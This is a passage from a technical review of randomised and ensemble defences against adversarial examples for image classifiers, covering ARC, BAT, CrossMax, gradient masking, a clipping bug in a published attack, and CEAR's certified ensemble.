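The strength of the push in step 3 matters because a weak push might leave the new member right and a strong one might undo earlier progress. Let $\delta$ be the change made so far in the round, $w$ the gradient of $z_c-z_j$ for the nearest boundary, and $\zeta$ the distance to it. When the boundary is within reach, ARC gives the push a weight of

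$$\beta=\frac{\eta}{\eta-\zeta}\left|\frac{w^\top\delta}{\|w\|_1}+\zeta\right|+\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is a small constant. For a linear member that is still right, this is enough to fool it whatever $\delta$ was.

In the example with perpendicular gradients, ARC first moves to (1, 0), which fools one member and halves the expected accuracy. The other member's boundary is 0.8 away, so with $\eta=1$ and $\rho=0.05$ the weight is 4.05. (With an l2 limit, the formulas use the l2 length of $w$.) Rescaling (1, 4.05) to length 1 gives (0.24, 0.97), which fools the second member but no longer the first, so the accuracy is still 50%. ARC's result is correct because no allowed change can fool both members.

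ARC uses gradients only to propose changes, then keeps or rejects each one based on the expected accuracy. For linear two-class members that all classify the original image correctly, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC finds a change that fools at least one member whenever such a change exists. They do not prove that it finds the change that fools the most members, and the guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks.

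### Claimed and measured accuracy

They trained BAT ensembles on CIFAR-10 with five network designs and attacked them at 8/255, using 20 iterations for both attacks.

| Network | Adversarial training alone, PGD | BAT ensemble, PGD on averaged loss | BAT ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 44.6% |
| VGG-16 | 49.0% | 57.8% | 42.9% |
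| ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |

ARC removed the whole apparent gain and left every ensemble below its own adversarially trained member. The gap between ensemble and member is smaller than it looks in the table, because ARC is also a slightly stronger attack than PGD on single networks. Under ARC, the adversarially trained ResNet-20 keeps 42.4% by itself, so the ensemble is less than two percentage points worse, not the five in the table.

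A short calculation shows that the 61.1% could not have been right. PGD fooled the ensemble's other member, the one trained on adversarial examples in the ordinary way, on every image. The ensemble used that weak member about 10% of the time. An attacker can run PGD on each member separately and keep the more damaging result. If PGD fools the robust member, at most 10% accuracy remains on that image, and otherwise fooling the weak member leaves at most 90%. The total is at most

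$$0.9\times45.7\%+0.1\times54.3\%\approx46.5\%.$$

The same calculation with Pinot and colleagues' figures gives about 45%, well below the reported 55%, provided their weak member was equally easy to fool. Attacking the members one at a time could have revealed the error. Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied how often the ensemble used each member, and under ARC the best choice was to use only the robust member.

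DVERGE, whose members share few weaknesses, shows the same problem. Dbouk and Shanbhag drew one of three DVERGE members at random and attacked the ensemble at 8/255. PGD on the averaged loss left 43.4% accuracy, about the same as for a single adversarially trained network, while ARC left 14.9%. Even the 14.9% may be partly due to how randomised ensembles are scored, because a change that fools two of the three members still leaves one-third accuracy on that image but would defeat a majority vote.

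### When a random draw can help

Random answers can still improve robustness if the members are suitable. In later work, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, gave the exact condition for two members. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the shares of images on which an attacker can fool each member. Let $s$ be the share on which the attacker can fool either member but never both with the same change. Drawing the members equally often gives an error rate under attack of

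$$\frac{r_1+r_2-s}{2}$$

if $s>|r_1-r_2|$. Otherwise no mixture beats the better member. Two members that an attacker can each fool on 55% of images, with $s=10\%$, would bring the error rate down to 50%.

BAT makes this condition hard to meet. For the ResNet-20 ensemble, $r_1$ is about 58% and $r_2$ is 100%, so $s$ would have to exceed 42% of all images, or almost three-quarters of the images on which an attacker can fool the robust member.

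Dbouk and Shanbhag therefore trained every member to be robust, using adversarial examples made against the whole randomised ensemble. With five ResNet-20 members, this method, BARRE, kept 47.4% accuracy under ARC, compared with 42.0% for one adversarially trained network. Picking at random among five networks they had adversarially trained independently gave 45.8%, so most of the modest gain came without training the networks as an ensemble.

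These figures all assume that the attacker gets one try per image. If a randomised ensemble answers correctly with probability $p$, it answers correctly $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. If an attacker can fool only BAT's weak member, which answers 10% of queries, a single try succeeds 10% of the time, but at least one of ten tries succeeds 65% of the time. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) measured this effect for a defence that adds random noise to its inputs. The defence's robust accuracy fell as the number of tries rose, while a deterministic version's stayed constant.

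Theorists have also qualified the original argument. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) shows that in two-class problems, for any randomised classifier, some deterministic one is at least as robust, though it may need a more complicated decision boundary. This can fail with more classes. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs data distributions on which random answers significantly reduce the lowest achievable error under attack. Neither result provides a way to train a network that reaches the optimum.

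*Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) proposes a newer attack than ARC, designed to have two properties that an attack on a randomised ensemble should have, effectiveness and maximality. Roughly, the attack should fool some member whenever that is possible, and it should not stop while it could fool another member as well. The paper shows that existing attacks lack at least one of these properties, so ARC's figures are still only upper bounds on robustness. New defences of this kind continue to appear, including *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026).

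### A front end that hides the gradient

Even an attack with a suitable objective can fail if it follows a bad gradient. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, deliberately produced an extreme case of this. They placed a small trainable network, the front end, before an ordinary image classifier. The front end was a convolutional denoiser with a skip connection, which carries the image past the other layers to the output. They froze the classifier and trained the front end on adversarial examples for at most one epoch, at a learning rate of around $10^{-6}$.

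After so little training, the front end returned nearly the same image it received, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed. But standard gradient attacks almost stopped working. Nothing in the design explains this, since every step is differentiable and skip connections normally help gradients flow. Boytsov and colleagues traced the gradients and found no infinite values and no sign of vanishing gradients.

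They then combined three such models into an ensemble that chooses among them at random each time it computes a prediction or a gradient. The table gives a vision transformer's accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with 99% confidence intervals.

| Model | PGD | Square Attack | PGD bypassing the front end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0 ± 1% | 1 ± 1% | not applicable |
| One model with front end | 96 ± 2% | 1 ± 2% | 0 ± 1% |
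| Random ensemble | 1 ± 1% | 78 ± 5% | not applicable |
| Random ensemble with front ends | 96 ± 2% | 81 ± 4% | 1 ± 1% |

The front end stops PGD but not Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs. Random choice stops Square Attack, probably because the attack keeps a change only when the output gets worse, and either the change or a new random draw could have caused the difference. Random choice doesn't stop PGD, but combining it with the front end stops both attacks.

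The attack in the last column exploits the fact that the front end $f$ barely alters the image. For a classifier $h$, the attacker uses the gradient of $h$ at $x'$, as if the front end were not there:

$$x'\leftarrow\Pi\big(x'+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(h(x'),y))\big).$$

The attacker then checks the result on the full model, $h(f(x'))$. Ten steps with five restarts were enough.

AutoAttack was much less effective than the bypass. Boytsov and colleagues used its version for random models, which averages gradients over 20 draws, and added Square Attack. The ensemble in the last row kept 74 ± 5% accuracy under these attacks. At the time, the best models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, scored 71.1% with extra training data and 66.6% without. The bypass reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 1 ± 1%, although a summary table in the same paper lists 5 ± 2%. On CIFAR-100,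 a similar ensemble kept 54 ± 7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 3 ± 1% under the bypass.

The paper's most striking score, 90.8 ± 2.5% under AutoAttack, belongs to a different ensemble. Its classifiers had adversarial training with changes of up to 2/255 before they received their front ends, and the attack used changes of up to 8/255. When Boytsov and colleagues ran AutoAttack's version of PGD on the classifier without its front end and transferred the resulting images to the full model, accuracy fell to 18.2 ± 3.6%. The remaining accuracy is plausible because these classifiers, unlike the ordinary ones in the table, had some real robustness.

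AutoAttack can work well on random ensembles whose gradients are sound. Boytsov and colleagues tested it on three adversarially trained networks with different designs and no front ends. For networks trained at 2/255, PGD that followed one random draw at a time left accuracy at 64 ± 6%, while AutoAttack left it at 29 ± 5%. The members' average accuracy under PGD was 30 ± 2%, so a single perturbation fooled them about as often as perturbations made for each member separately. Averaging gradients worked here because the members shared most of their weaknesses, which diversity training tries to prevent.

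## Ensemble Everything Everywhere: a robust combination rule under dispute

Boytsov and colleagues deliberately misled AutoAttack with a random ensemble and a masked gradient. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) also combines random changes with an ensemble, but it is intended as a real defence. Under AutoAttack, the defence rivalled the best adversarially trained networks. Its most original part is CrossMax, a combination rule meant to stop one overconfident member from deciding the outcome. The paper's main models learn from ordinary labels, but CrossMax uses only the members' logits, so a soft-label ensemble could use it.

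### Four copies of the image and a classifier on every layer

The defence starts from a single network. It shrinks a 32×32 CIFAR image to 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4 pixels, enlarges the copies back to full size, and stacks all four versions into one input. Each version also gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from human vision, where tiny involuntary eye movements constantly shift the image on the retina.

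Shrinking an image weakens fine, noise-like changes but lets broad, smooth ones through. Suppose each pixel of the 4×4 copy is the average of an 8×8 block. If an attacker moves the 64 values in a block up or down at random by 8/255, their average typically moves by only about 1/255. If the attacker moves them all in the same direction, the average moves by the full 8/255.

For the main experiments, Fort and Lakshminarayanan took ResNet-152, a deep network pretrained on a large photo collection, replaced its first and last layers, and trained it further on the stacked images. The learning rate had to be low because at higher rates the network could still classify clean images well but did poorly under AutoAttack.

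Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attached a small linear classifier to each intermediate layer. When they attacked a network's final output on 128 CIFAR-10 images, most of the layer classifiers still gave the right answer, and only the last few gave the attacker's target class much probability. Attacking one layer's classifier reduced that layer's accuracy to zero but mostly spared distant layers. They therefore treat the layers as members of a "self-ensemble". However, each attack targeted only one layer, so these experiments don't show whether the layers would resist an attack on all of them at once. DVERGE's members also shared few weaknesses, and an attack on their combined output still succeeded.

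### CrossMax on a small table of logits

Fort and Lakshminarayanan based CrossMax on the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so an extravagant bid does not set the price. In the same way, CrossMax ignores the most extreme score for each class. If $z_{m,k}$ is the logit that member $m$ gives class $k$, the rule computes

$$a_{m,k}=z_{m,k}-\max_j z_{m,j},\qquad b_{m,k}=a_{m,k}-\max_n a_{n,k},\qquad y_k=\mathrm{median}_m\,b_{m,k},$$

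and returns the class with the highest $y_k$. The first subtraction removes each member's highest logit from all its logits, and the second removes each class's highest remaining score. In a self-ensemble the early layers are less accurate than the late ones, so the rule takes a high-ranking score for each class, such as the third-highest, instead of the median.

In the example below, the image shows a cat. Two members favor cat by a small margin, and the third favors dog by a very large one. Each cell lists the scores for cat, dog and truck.

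| | Logits | After the first subtraction | After the second subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 4, 2, 0 | 0, −2, −4 | 0, −2, −2 |
| Member 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 0, −1, −2 | 0, −1, 0 |
| Member 3 | 1, 12, 0 | −11, 0, −12 | −11, 0, −10 |
| Combined | Average: 2.7, 5.3, 0.3 (dog) | | Median: 0, −1, −2 (cat) |

The average returns "dog" and CrossMax returns "cat". Raising the third member's logit for "dog" from 12 to 1,000 would not change CrossMax's output, so the attacker has to fool a second member.

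The median largely determines the result here, and the second subtraction changes only the scores for "truck". After the first subtraction, the class each member ranks first has a score of 0. Any class that at least one member ranks first therefore has a highest score of 0, and the second subtraction doesn't change its scores. It raises the scores only of classes that no member ranks first, which can let one of them win. Suppose three members rank three different wrong classes first, and after the first subtraction "cat" has scores of −4, −4.5 and −5 while "dog" has 0, −3 and −4. The median is −3 for "dog" and −4.5 for "cat", so "dog" is ahead. The second subtraction raises the scores for "cat" to 0, −0.5 and −1, and "cat" wins. This can make the correct class win when an attack has pushed each member towards a different error, but it can also make a wrong class win in the same way.

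Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the rule on ten separately trained ResNet-18 networks, using two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks. With changes of 4/255, the ensemble kept 4% accuracy with the median alone or with the first subtraction added, and 22% with both subtractions. When the order of the subtractions was reversed, accuracy was 0%. They took the 22% as a sign that CrossMax made a group of fragile networks more robust.

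### The AutoAttack scores

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the complete defence with the version of AutoAttack for random models, which runs two gradient attacks in sequence. The table gives two scores for each dataset at 8/255. Their main result is the re-tested score, for which they ran the altered images through the network again and counted the correct answers. The other score, the running count, is lower because it counts an image as wrong once either attack has fooled the network on it.

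| Model | CIFAR-10, re-tested | CIFAR-10, running count | CIFAR-100, re-tested | CIFAR-100, running count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-resolution network | 41.4% | 21.9% | 25.0% | 13.3% |
| Self-ensemble | 53.1% | 43.8% | 46.3% | 30.1% |
| Three self-ensembles | 71.9% | 68.8% | 48.2% | 37.3% |
| Three self-ensembles, brief adversarial training | 78.1% | 72.7% | 51.3% | 43.0% |
| Best model on RobustBench | 73.7% | 73.7% | 42.7% | 42.7% |

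By the re-tested score, three self-ensembles combined with CrossMax came close to the best published model on CIFAR-10 and beat the best on CIFAR-100 by more than five percentage points. After a few epochs of single-step adversarial training, they beat the best published models on both datasets. These results would have been striking, since the leading models had required heavy adversarial training.

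The defence's lead depends on how one counts successful attacks. The defence draws new noise each time, so an image that fooled it during the attack may not fool it again. A running count still records that image as a success for the attacker. On this count, the version without adversarial training falls behind the leader on both datasets, and the adversarially trained version is roughly level with it. The running count is not clearly the correct one, because it includes successes that came from a lucky draw of noise, but an attacker who can try repeatedly can also benefit from lucky draws.

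The samples were also small. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used 128 images for these CIFAR-10 scores and 512 for the self-ensembles on CIFAR-100. The 78.1% score means the model classified 100 of the 128 images correctly. The leader's rate would give about 94, so the apparent record on CIFAR-10 is a lead of about six images.

A larger problem is that both attacks follow gradients. During development, Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also used the full suite, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack, but without the settings for random models. Boytsov and colleagues' ensemble showed that random answers can defeat Square Attack while masked gradients defeat the suite's other attacks.

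### Attack images that people can read

Fort and Lakshminarayanan offered a second kind of evidence, which seemed to count against masking. Attacks on ordinary networks look like noise to a person, but the changes made by following the gradient of their own network made visual sense. Attacks turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle, and a white cloud into the snow on a mountain. Starting from plain grey, 400 gradient steps produced recognisable pictures of the target classes. Other networks often classified these pictures as the target classes too. When pictures were made in the same way against an ordinary network and a leading adversarially trained one, only the network used to make each picture classified it as the target class.

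"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" proposed that a model whose attacks typically look meaningful to people will also be robust. If following the gradient produces an image of an apple, the gradient evidently contains real information about apples and does not look masked.

But many of the pictures needed changes far beyond the standard limit of 8/255. The pear, cloud and elephant examples allowed up to 128/255, and an attack that turned a bicycle into a snake used 64/255. These pictures show what following the gradient produces when the changes can be large, but a noise-like change within the standard limit could still fool the network.

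The design of the input also makes the gradient look like a picture. Let $R_r$ be the operation that shrinks the image to resolution $r$ and enlarges it again, and let $g_r$ be the gradient with respect to that version. Ignoring the random changes, the gradient with respect to the original image is

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{r\in\{32,16,8,4\}}R_r^{\top}g_r .$$

The terms for the three small copies are blurred patterns whether or not the network is robust. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attacked ordinary pretrained classifiers that had no defences. They used a change built from many resolutions at once and added random shifts and noise during the search. The attacks again produced recognisable pictures. The way the change is built can therefore make an attack readable even when the classifier is not robust.

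### How CrossMax hides useful gradients

In the example with the cat, CrossMax gives "cat" a score of 0. That score is a member's highest logit minus itself, so it stays at 0 under any small change to the image and its gradient is zero. The score for "dog" is −1, which is member 2's logit for "dog" minus its logit for "cat", so member 1 has no influence on it.

Yet fooling member 1 would work just as well, because "dog" would then have two of the three votes. Member 1 has a gap of 2 to close, compared with 1 for the other member, but suppose its gap shrinks ten times as fast for the same change to the image. Fooling member 1 then takes a change only one fifth as large, and the gradient of the score for "dog" does not show this.

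The gradient also changes direction abruptly when the attack alters the image enough that a different member supplies the median. Fort and Lakshminarayanan counted this as a strength because it makes the attacker's search harder, but that does not remove the adversarial examples. Using the third-highest score can be worse still. If three layers rank "cat" first and three others rank "dog" first, both classes score exactly 0 and neither score has a gradient.

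Fort and Lakshminarayanan did check for accidental gradient masking. They took a CIFAR-100 self-ensemble that had brief adversarial training and used the second-highest score for each class, then replaced that score with a mean. Robust accuracy fell from 57.8% to 39.1%. They argued that masking would have caused a larger drop. However, noise and the network itself can mask gradients under either rule, and a drop of almost a third is hard to dismiss. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also skipped the simple further step of testing the images that fooled the mean version on the CrossMax version.

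In *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, Jordan ran such a test on the combination rule alone, training ten networks and combining them both with CrossMax and in the standard way.

| PGD attack computed on | CrossMax accuracy | Standard ensemble accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The CrossMax ensemble | 77.8% | 78.4% |
| The standard ensemble | 2.2% | 2.4% |

The images in the first row fooled neither ensemble, so the attack on CrossMax had mostly failed to find a harmful direction. Images made without CrossMax's gradient fooled both ensembles almost every time. CrossMax therefore added no robustness in this test, and the whole difference between 77.8% and 2.2% was due to masking. Fort and Lakshminarayanan measured a lower figure, about 17%, for their own CrossMax ensemble. Jordan suggests this is because AutoAttack's gradient attacks partly overcome the masking.

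### The attack on the complete defence

The full defence also uses noise, several resolutions and layer classifiers, any of which might add robustness that Jordan's ten networks lacked. Jie Zhang and three colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, attacked the full defence in November 2024. The figures here come from their February 2025 correction.

They first looked for signs of masking. The loss around an image was spiky, as expected when the combination rule keeps switching between members and the noise keeps changing. They also ran a unit test, which modifies the network so that every image has an adversarial example within reach. A sound attack should find nearly all of these, but the standard attack they used found only 60%, so it could fail on this defence even when an adversarial example existed.

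They then improved the attack in stages. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Transfer from a copy that uses a plain mean | 32.6% |
| Averaging over the defence's randomness | 27.5% |
| Further tuning | 11.3% |
| Best of both attacks | 10.9% |

PGD with many steps already lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did, so AutoAttack was far from the worst case. Leaving CrossMax out while computing the attack caused the largest single drop, 21 percentage points. Averaging over random draws lowered accuracy by only five points, but this doesn't show that randomness was a minor obstacle, because the effect of each improvement depends on those made before it. In the last row, an image counts as robust only if it survived both of the combined attacks. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% under AutoAttack to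 13.6%.

Plain ensembles in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's tests had almost no accuracy left at 8/255, so 10.9% may reflect a little real robustness. It may also reflect adversarial examples that the attack still failed to find. Adversarial training keeps around 50% accuracy at the same perturbation limit.

In the master's thesis *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, Jabary (2025) reached a compatible conclusion in a different way. Jabary retrained the self-ensemble on CIFAR-10 with and without three additions to training: the random changes to the image, a shuffling of the resolutions, and brief adversarial training. Attacks on the ensemble's output were generally ineffective, but without the additions, PGD aimed at the final layer or an intermediate one could bring accuracy close to zero. One would expect this pattern if the combination rule masks the gradient. Jabary had hoped that the design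 alone would match the best defences, but concluded that it does not without adversarial training.

### Why a copy with a simpler rule is a fair attack

Zhang and colleagues attacked a copy of the defence itself, replacing only its last step because they knew that this step spoils the gradient. That choice makes the attack adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues had done much the same to EMPIR, whose members vote. The transferred attack on CLDL, by contrast, used a separate ensemble.

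The attack uses the copy only to generate altered images, and an image counts as a success only if it fools the real defence, with CrossMax in place. The simplification can therefore make the attack miss adversarial examples, but it cannot produce false ones.

Attacking a plain mean of the members can work better than attacking CrossMax itself because the two rules agree once most members are wrong in the same way. If more than half of the members rank "dog" first, the median score for "dog" is 0. No class can score higher, so CrossMax returns "dog", ties aside. An attacker who pushes all the members towards "dog" will eventually reach that majority, and the plain mean gives a steady direction for doing so because every member contributes at every step.

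The rules do differ when one member dominates. In the table of logits above, the plain average is wrong even before the attack, while CrossMax is right. An attacker who stopped as soon as the copy made an error would often not have broken the real defence. The attack has to continue until CrossMax fails too, and it may waste effort on a member that is already badly wrong. This is one reason to combine this attack with a second one, even though the gain here was only 0.4 points.

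### The error in the first version

The first version of this evaluation reported far lower accuracy, 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Fort tried to reproduce the attack in late 2024, got inconsistent results and found the cause in the code. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes the cause in detail.

The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Within a round, the code correctly kept the image within 8/255 of where the round had started. But each new round started from the previous round's output, and the code measured the limit from there. If $x_n$ is the image after round $n$ and $x_0$ the original, this guarantees only

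$$\|x_n-x_0\|_\infty\le n\cdot\frac{8}{255}.$$

Fort measured changes of about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. Twenty rounds could reach 160/255. A change of 128/255 is enough to turn any image uniform grey, so no classifier could resist changes that large. The correct procedure clips the total change relative to the original image in every round.

Zhang agreed with this diagnosis by email on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr publicly acknowledged the mistake two days later. The correction raised the accuracy remaining under attack from 4% to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 1% to 13.6% on CIFAR-100. Fort was right that the original figures greatly understated the defence's robustness. But the corrected attack still removes more than four-fifths of the accuracy that AutoAttack leaves on CIFAR-10, and more than two-thirds on CIFAR-100.

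Fort also objects that Zhang and colleagues attacked a weak model based on a quick public demonstration. A stronger self-ensemble, which used all 54 layers of the network, kept over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under Fort's own attack within 8/255. Fort calls this figure preliminary and gives no sample size. It does not conflict with the 13.6%, since the models differ, and it is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Even if it is accurate, it is less than half of the 46.3% that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported for a single self-ensemble, and well below the 42.7% of the best adversarially trained model. The demonstration model also does not look especially weak under AutoAttack. Its 61.8% on CIFAR-10 lies between the published scores for self-ensembles without adversarial training (53.1%) and with brief adversarial training (67.9%).

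### Do people still see the same thing?

Fort also makes an argument that would change which attacks count as successful. Robust accuracy assumes that a change of at most 8/255 never alters what an image shows. If an attack makes a picture of a house look like a road to people as well, it seems odd to count the label "road" as an error.

The evidence comes from a lecture in Lausanne in November 2024, where Fort showed the audience two images that had fooled the self-ensemble within the limit and gave them a short list of classes to choose from. Most saw a road where the original showed a house, and a mountain where it showed the sea. In the 2024 paper, Fort and Lakshminarayanan had taken their results as a reason to doubt that people are vulnerable to adversarial changes. The later argument is compatible with this if the changes add real features of the new class, which people then correctly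 see.

The principle is sound, and CIFAR images are so small that some are ambiguous even before an attack. But two hand-picked images cannot show how often this happens, and a short list of answers makes people more likely to choose the attacker's class. The note does not give the audience size.

The effect would also have to be very common to support the original claim. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's CIFAR-100 self-ensemble classified about 66% of clean images correctly. If the model that Zhang and colleagues attacked was equally accurate, their attack fooled it on about 52% of all images. To bring the score back from 13.6% to 47.9%, people would have to share the model's mistake on about two-thirds of those. The same allowance would have to apply to adversarially trained networks, so their scores would rise too. A proper test would show people a random sample of successful attacks on both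 kinds of network, alongside unaltered images, and let them choose among all 100 classes.

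## CEAR: distilled students, added noise and a certificate

None of the ensembles discussed so far has a guarantee, so a better attack could lower any of their scores. In *CEAR* (short for "certified ensemble adversarial robustness"), Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) combine distilled soft labels, several networks and random noise with a mathematical certificate that gives a lower bound on robustness. They attack the members one at a time, so their results are weak evidence about an attack on the whole ensemble. The certificate holds against every attack within its radius, but it covers a different classifier from the one they attacked.

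### Five students and two ways to combine them

Teacher networks first turn each clean image into a soft label, using a softmax with a raised temperature. CEAR has five students, whose labels come from teachers at temperatures of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. A student sees the image with random noise added, but its target is the teacher's label $t(x)$ for the clean image:

$$L=-\sum_k t_k(x)\log p_k(x+\epsilon),\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N\big(0,(\sigma+\beta)^2I\big).$$

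The student therefore learns to give noisy copies the same answer as the original. The number $\beta$, which lies between $-\sigma/2$ and $+\sigma/2$, shifts the noise level, so a base level of $\sigma=0.25$ gives actual levels from 0.125 to 0.375. Sadig and colleagues expect this variation to give the students fewer shared weaknesses.

These temperatures are far below the 100 that made defensive distillation's gradients round to zero. Even if the students also train at the raised temperature, a logit gap of 5 grows to at most 30. A wrong class then has a probability of about $10^{-13}$, which a computer can still store. Distillation alone is therefore unlikely to hide CEAR's gradients completely.

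At prediction time, CEAR adds fresh noise (standard deviation 0.03 on CIFAR-10) to the image before the students process it. The noise is meant to hide the exact logits from the attacker, because Carlini and Wagner had used logits to defeat defensive distillation.

CEAR has two combination rules. The first is a weighted average of the students' probabilities,

$$\hat p(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{5}\lambda_m p_m(x),\qquad \lambda_m=\frac{a_m}{\sum_j a_j},$$

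where $a_m$ is student $m$'s certified accuracy on a separate set of images. If those accuracies ran evenly from 45% to 55%, the weights would run only from 0.18 to 0.22, so the rule would hardly differ from a plain average.

The second rule is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the students' probability vectors:

$$\hat q(x)=\arg\min_q\sum_{m=1}^{5}\|q-p_m(x)\|_2 .$$

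With two classes, all the vectors lie on a line, so the geometric median is the ordinary median and the rule amounts to a majority vote. If the students give the correct class 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.01 and 0.01, the mean is 0.36, which predicts the wrong class, but the median is 0.6, which predicts the right one. However, in a passage on the resources needed to run CEAR, Sadig and colleagues describe the same rule as an average of log-probabilities. Averaging log-probabilities would get this example wrong, so anyone testing CEAR needs to check which rule the code uses.

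### Two forerunners and their attacks

CEAR's prediction noise comes from the defences in two earlier papers co-written by Reza Samavi, who also co-wrote CEAR. In *Towards Robust Deep Learning With Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020), Liang and Samavi trained 50 networks at temperatures from 10 to 500, added noise to the input and combined the networks' predictions by voting. The journal version, *Advanced defensive distillation with ensemble voting and noisy logits* (2023), presents the method as a way to repair defensive distillation.

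Liang and Samavi add the noise to the input because an attacker could average out noise added directly to the logits. But an attacker can also average over input noise, using expectation over transformation. This doesn't recover the noise-free logits, but the attacker doesn't need them, because the ensemble's predictions are based on noisy logits. An attacker who has the weights can also run the networks without noise.

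Liang and Samavi tested the ensemble with the Carlini-Wagner attack on one network at a time. They also attacked it with the sum of the changes computed for two or three networks. The table shows the ensemble's accuracy on MNIST, from tests on 15 to 30 original images.

| Attack | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Change made for one network | 90.5% | 86.0% |
| Changes for two networks, added | 66.3% | 94.1% |
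| Changes for three networks, added | 22.2% | 72.2% |

Without noise, changes designed to fool three of the 50 networks defeated the vote more than three-quarters of the time, which suggests that the networks shared many weaknesses. On CIFAR-10, accuracy never fell below 85%, but no attack in the paper used the combined vote.

Yazdani, Karimi and Samavi (2023), in *DENL*, used ten networks with temperatures from 10 to 100. They varied the networks' designs and then trained them together so that their outputs would correlate with the correct labels but less with each other. With added noise, this ensemble correctly classified 98.3% of the CIFAR-10 images made to fool one member and 97.5% of those made by adding two changes.

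These attacks were not designed to fool the whole ensemble and were weak when used that way. Yazdani and colleagues set the attack's confidence parameter $\kappa$ to 0, so each change only just fooled its own target. Carlini and Wagner had needed $\kappa=40$ before all their examples transferred to a distilled network. For the combined attack, Yazdani and colleagues added the two smallest changes available and did not adjust the sum to fool the vote.

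The apparent benefit of noise is also partly due to the noisy ensemble facing a smaller attack. For ten MNIST networks of the same design, noise raised accuracy under attack from 31.8% to 82.1%. But figures in Yazdani and colleagues' supplement imply that the attack's average change to an image also shrank, from about 23% of the image's length to about 13%.

Both earlier papers build on defensive distillation, but the training they describe only raises the temperature. CEAR is the first in this line of work to describe how students learn from a teacher's soft labels.

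### What the attack on CEAR measured

Sadig and colleagues also attacked one member at a time and measured success "across the ensemble". They compared CEAR with SWEEN, an earlier weighted ensemble of smoothed networks, and with a single network trained on noisy images, which they attacked directly.

| Model, CIFAR-10 | Attack computed on | Clean accuracy | Success, l2 limit 0.35 | Success, l-infinity limit 0.03 |
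|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | The same network | 75.0% | 33.2% | 96.6% |
| SWEEN | One member | 80.2% | 45.3% | 60.1% |
| CEAR, geometric median, no varied noise | One member | 84.6% | 19.9% | 48.3% |
| CEAR, weighted average | One member | 81.0% | 16.8% | 46.0% |

The single network faced a white-box attack and CEAR faced a transferred one, so the drop from 97% to 46% does not show that CEAR is more robust than the single network. The comparison with SWEEN is fairer because both ensembles faced transferred attacks, but it measures only how well attacks transfer between members.

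This can be far from the ensemble's robustness, as a simple case shows. Suppose five members decide by majority vote, each has a margin of 1, and their gradients have length 1 and are at right angles. An attack on one member fools it with a change of length 1 but doesn't affect the others, so it never changes the vote, however large it is. An attack on three members at once needs a change of length $\sqrt3$, about 1.73, and fools the ensemble.

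A 46% success rate against CEAR is high for a transferred attack. The success rates must count only images the model classified correctly before the attack, because the 16.8% in the table is lower than CEAR's 19% error rate on clean images. If a success means the combined decision was wrong, a 46% success rate leaves about 44% accuracy overall. Adversarially trained networks keep around 50% accuracy at a similar limit, even under direct attack.

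Sadig and colleagues could have learned more from the same five single-member attacks by counting an image as broken if any of them fooled the ensemble. The success rate would stay at 46% if the attacks all worked on the same images and rise to about 95% if they succeeded independently, and the true figure is probably in between. However, the paper doesn't make clear whether 46% refers to the ensemble's combined decision or to the members' separate errors.

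They used AutoAttack without Square Attack, its only gradient-free part. They write that this subset can detect gradient masking, but Square Attack is the most useful part for detecting it. The omission matters because CEAR's stated aims include obfuscating gradients. The appendix adds more certified accuracies but no more attacks, so the paper reports no attack on the combined output.

### How to attack the whole ensemble

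An attacker can target either rule through the combined prediction $\hat q$, which equals $\hat p$ for the weighted average. For a wrong class $j$ and $n$ draws of the prediction noise, a suitable loss to raise is

$$L_j(x')=\log\frac1n\sum_{r=1}^n\hat q_j(x',\epsilon_r)-\log\frac1n\sum_{r=1}^n\hat q_y(x',\epsilon_r)+\frac{c}{nM}\sum_{r,m}\big(z_{m,j}-z_{m,y}\big)(x'+\epsilon_r).$$

This adapts the loss for attacking CLDL directly by averaging over the noise. The attacker should again try several values of $c$ and target every wrong class. If the deployed model draws separate noise for each student, as a diagram caption in the paper suggests, the attack should too.

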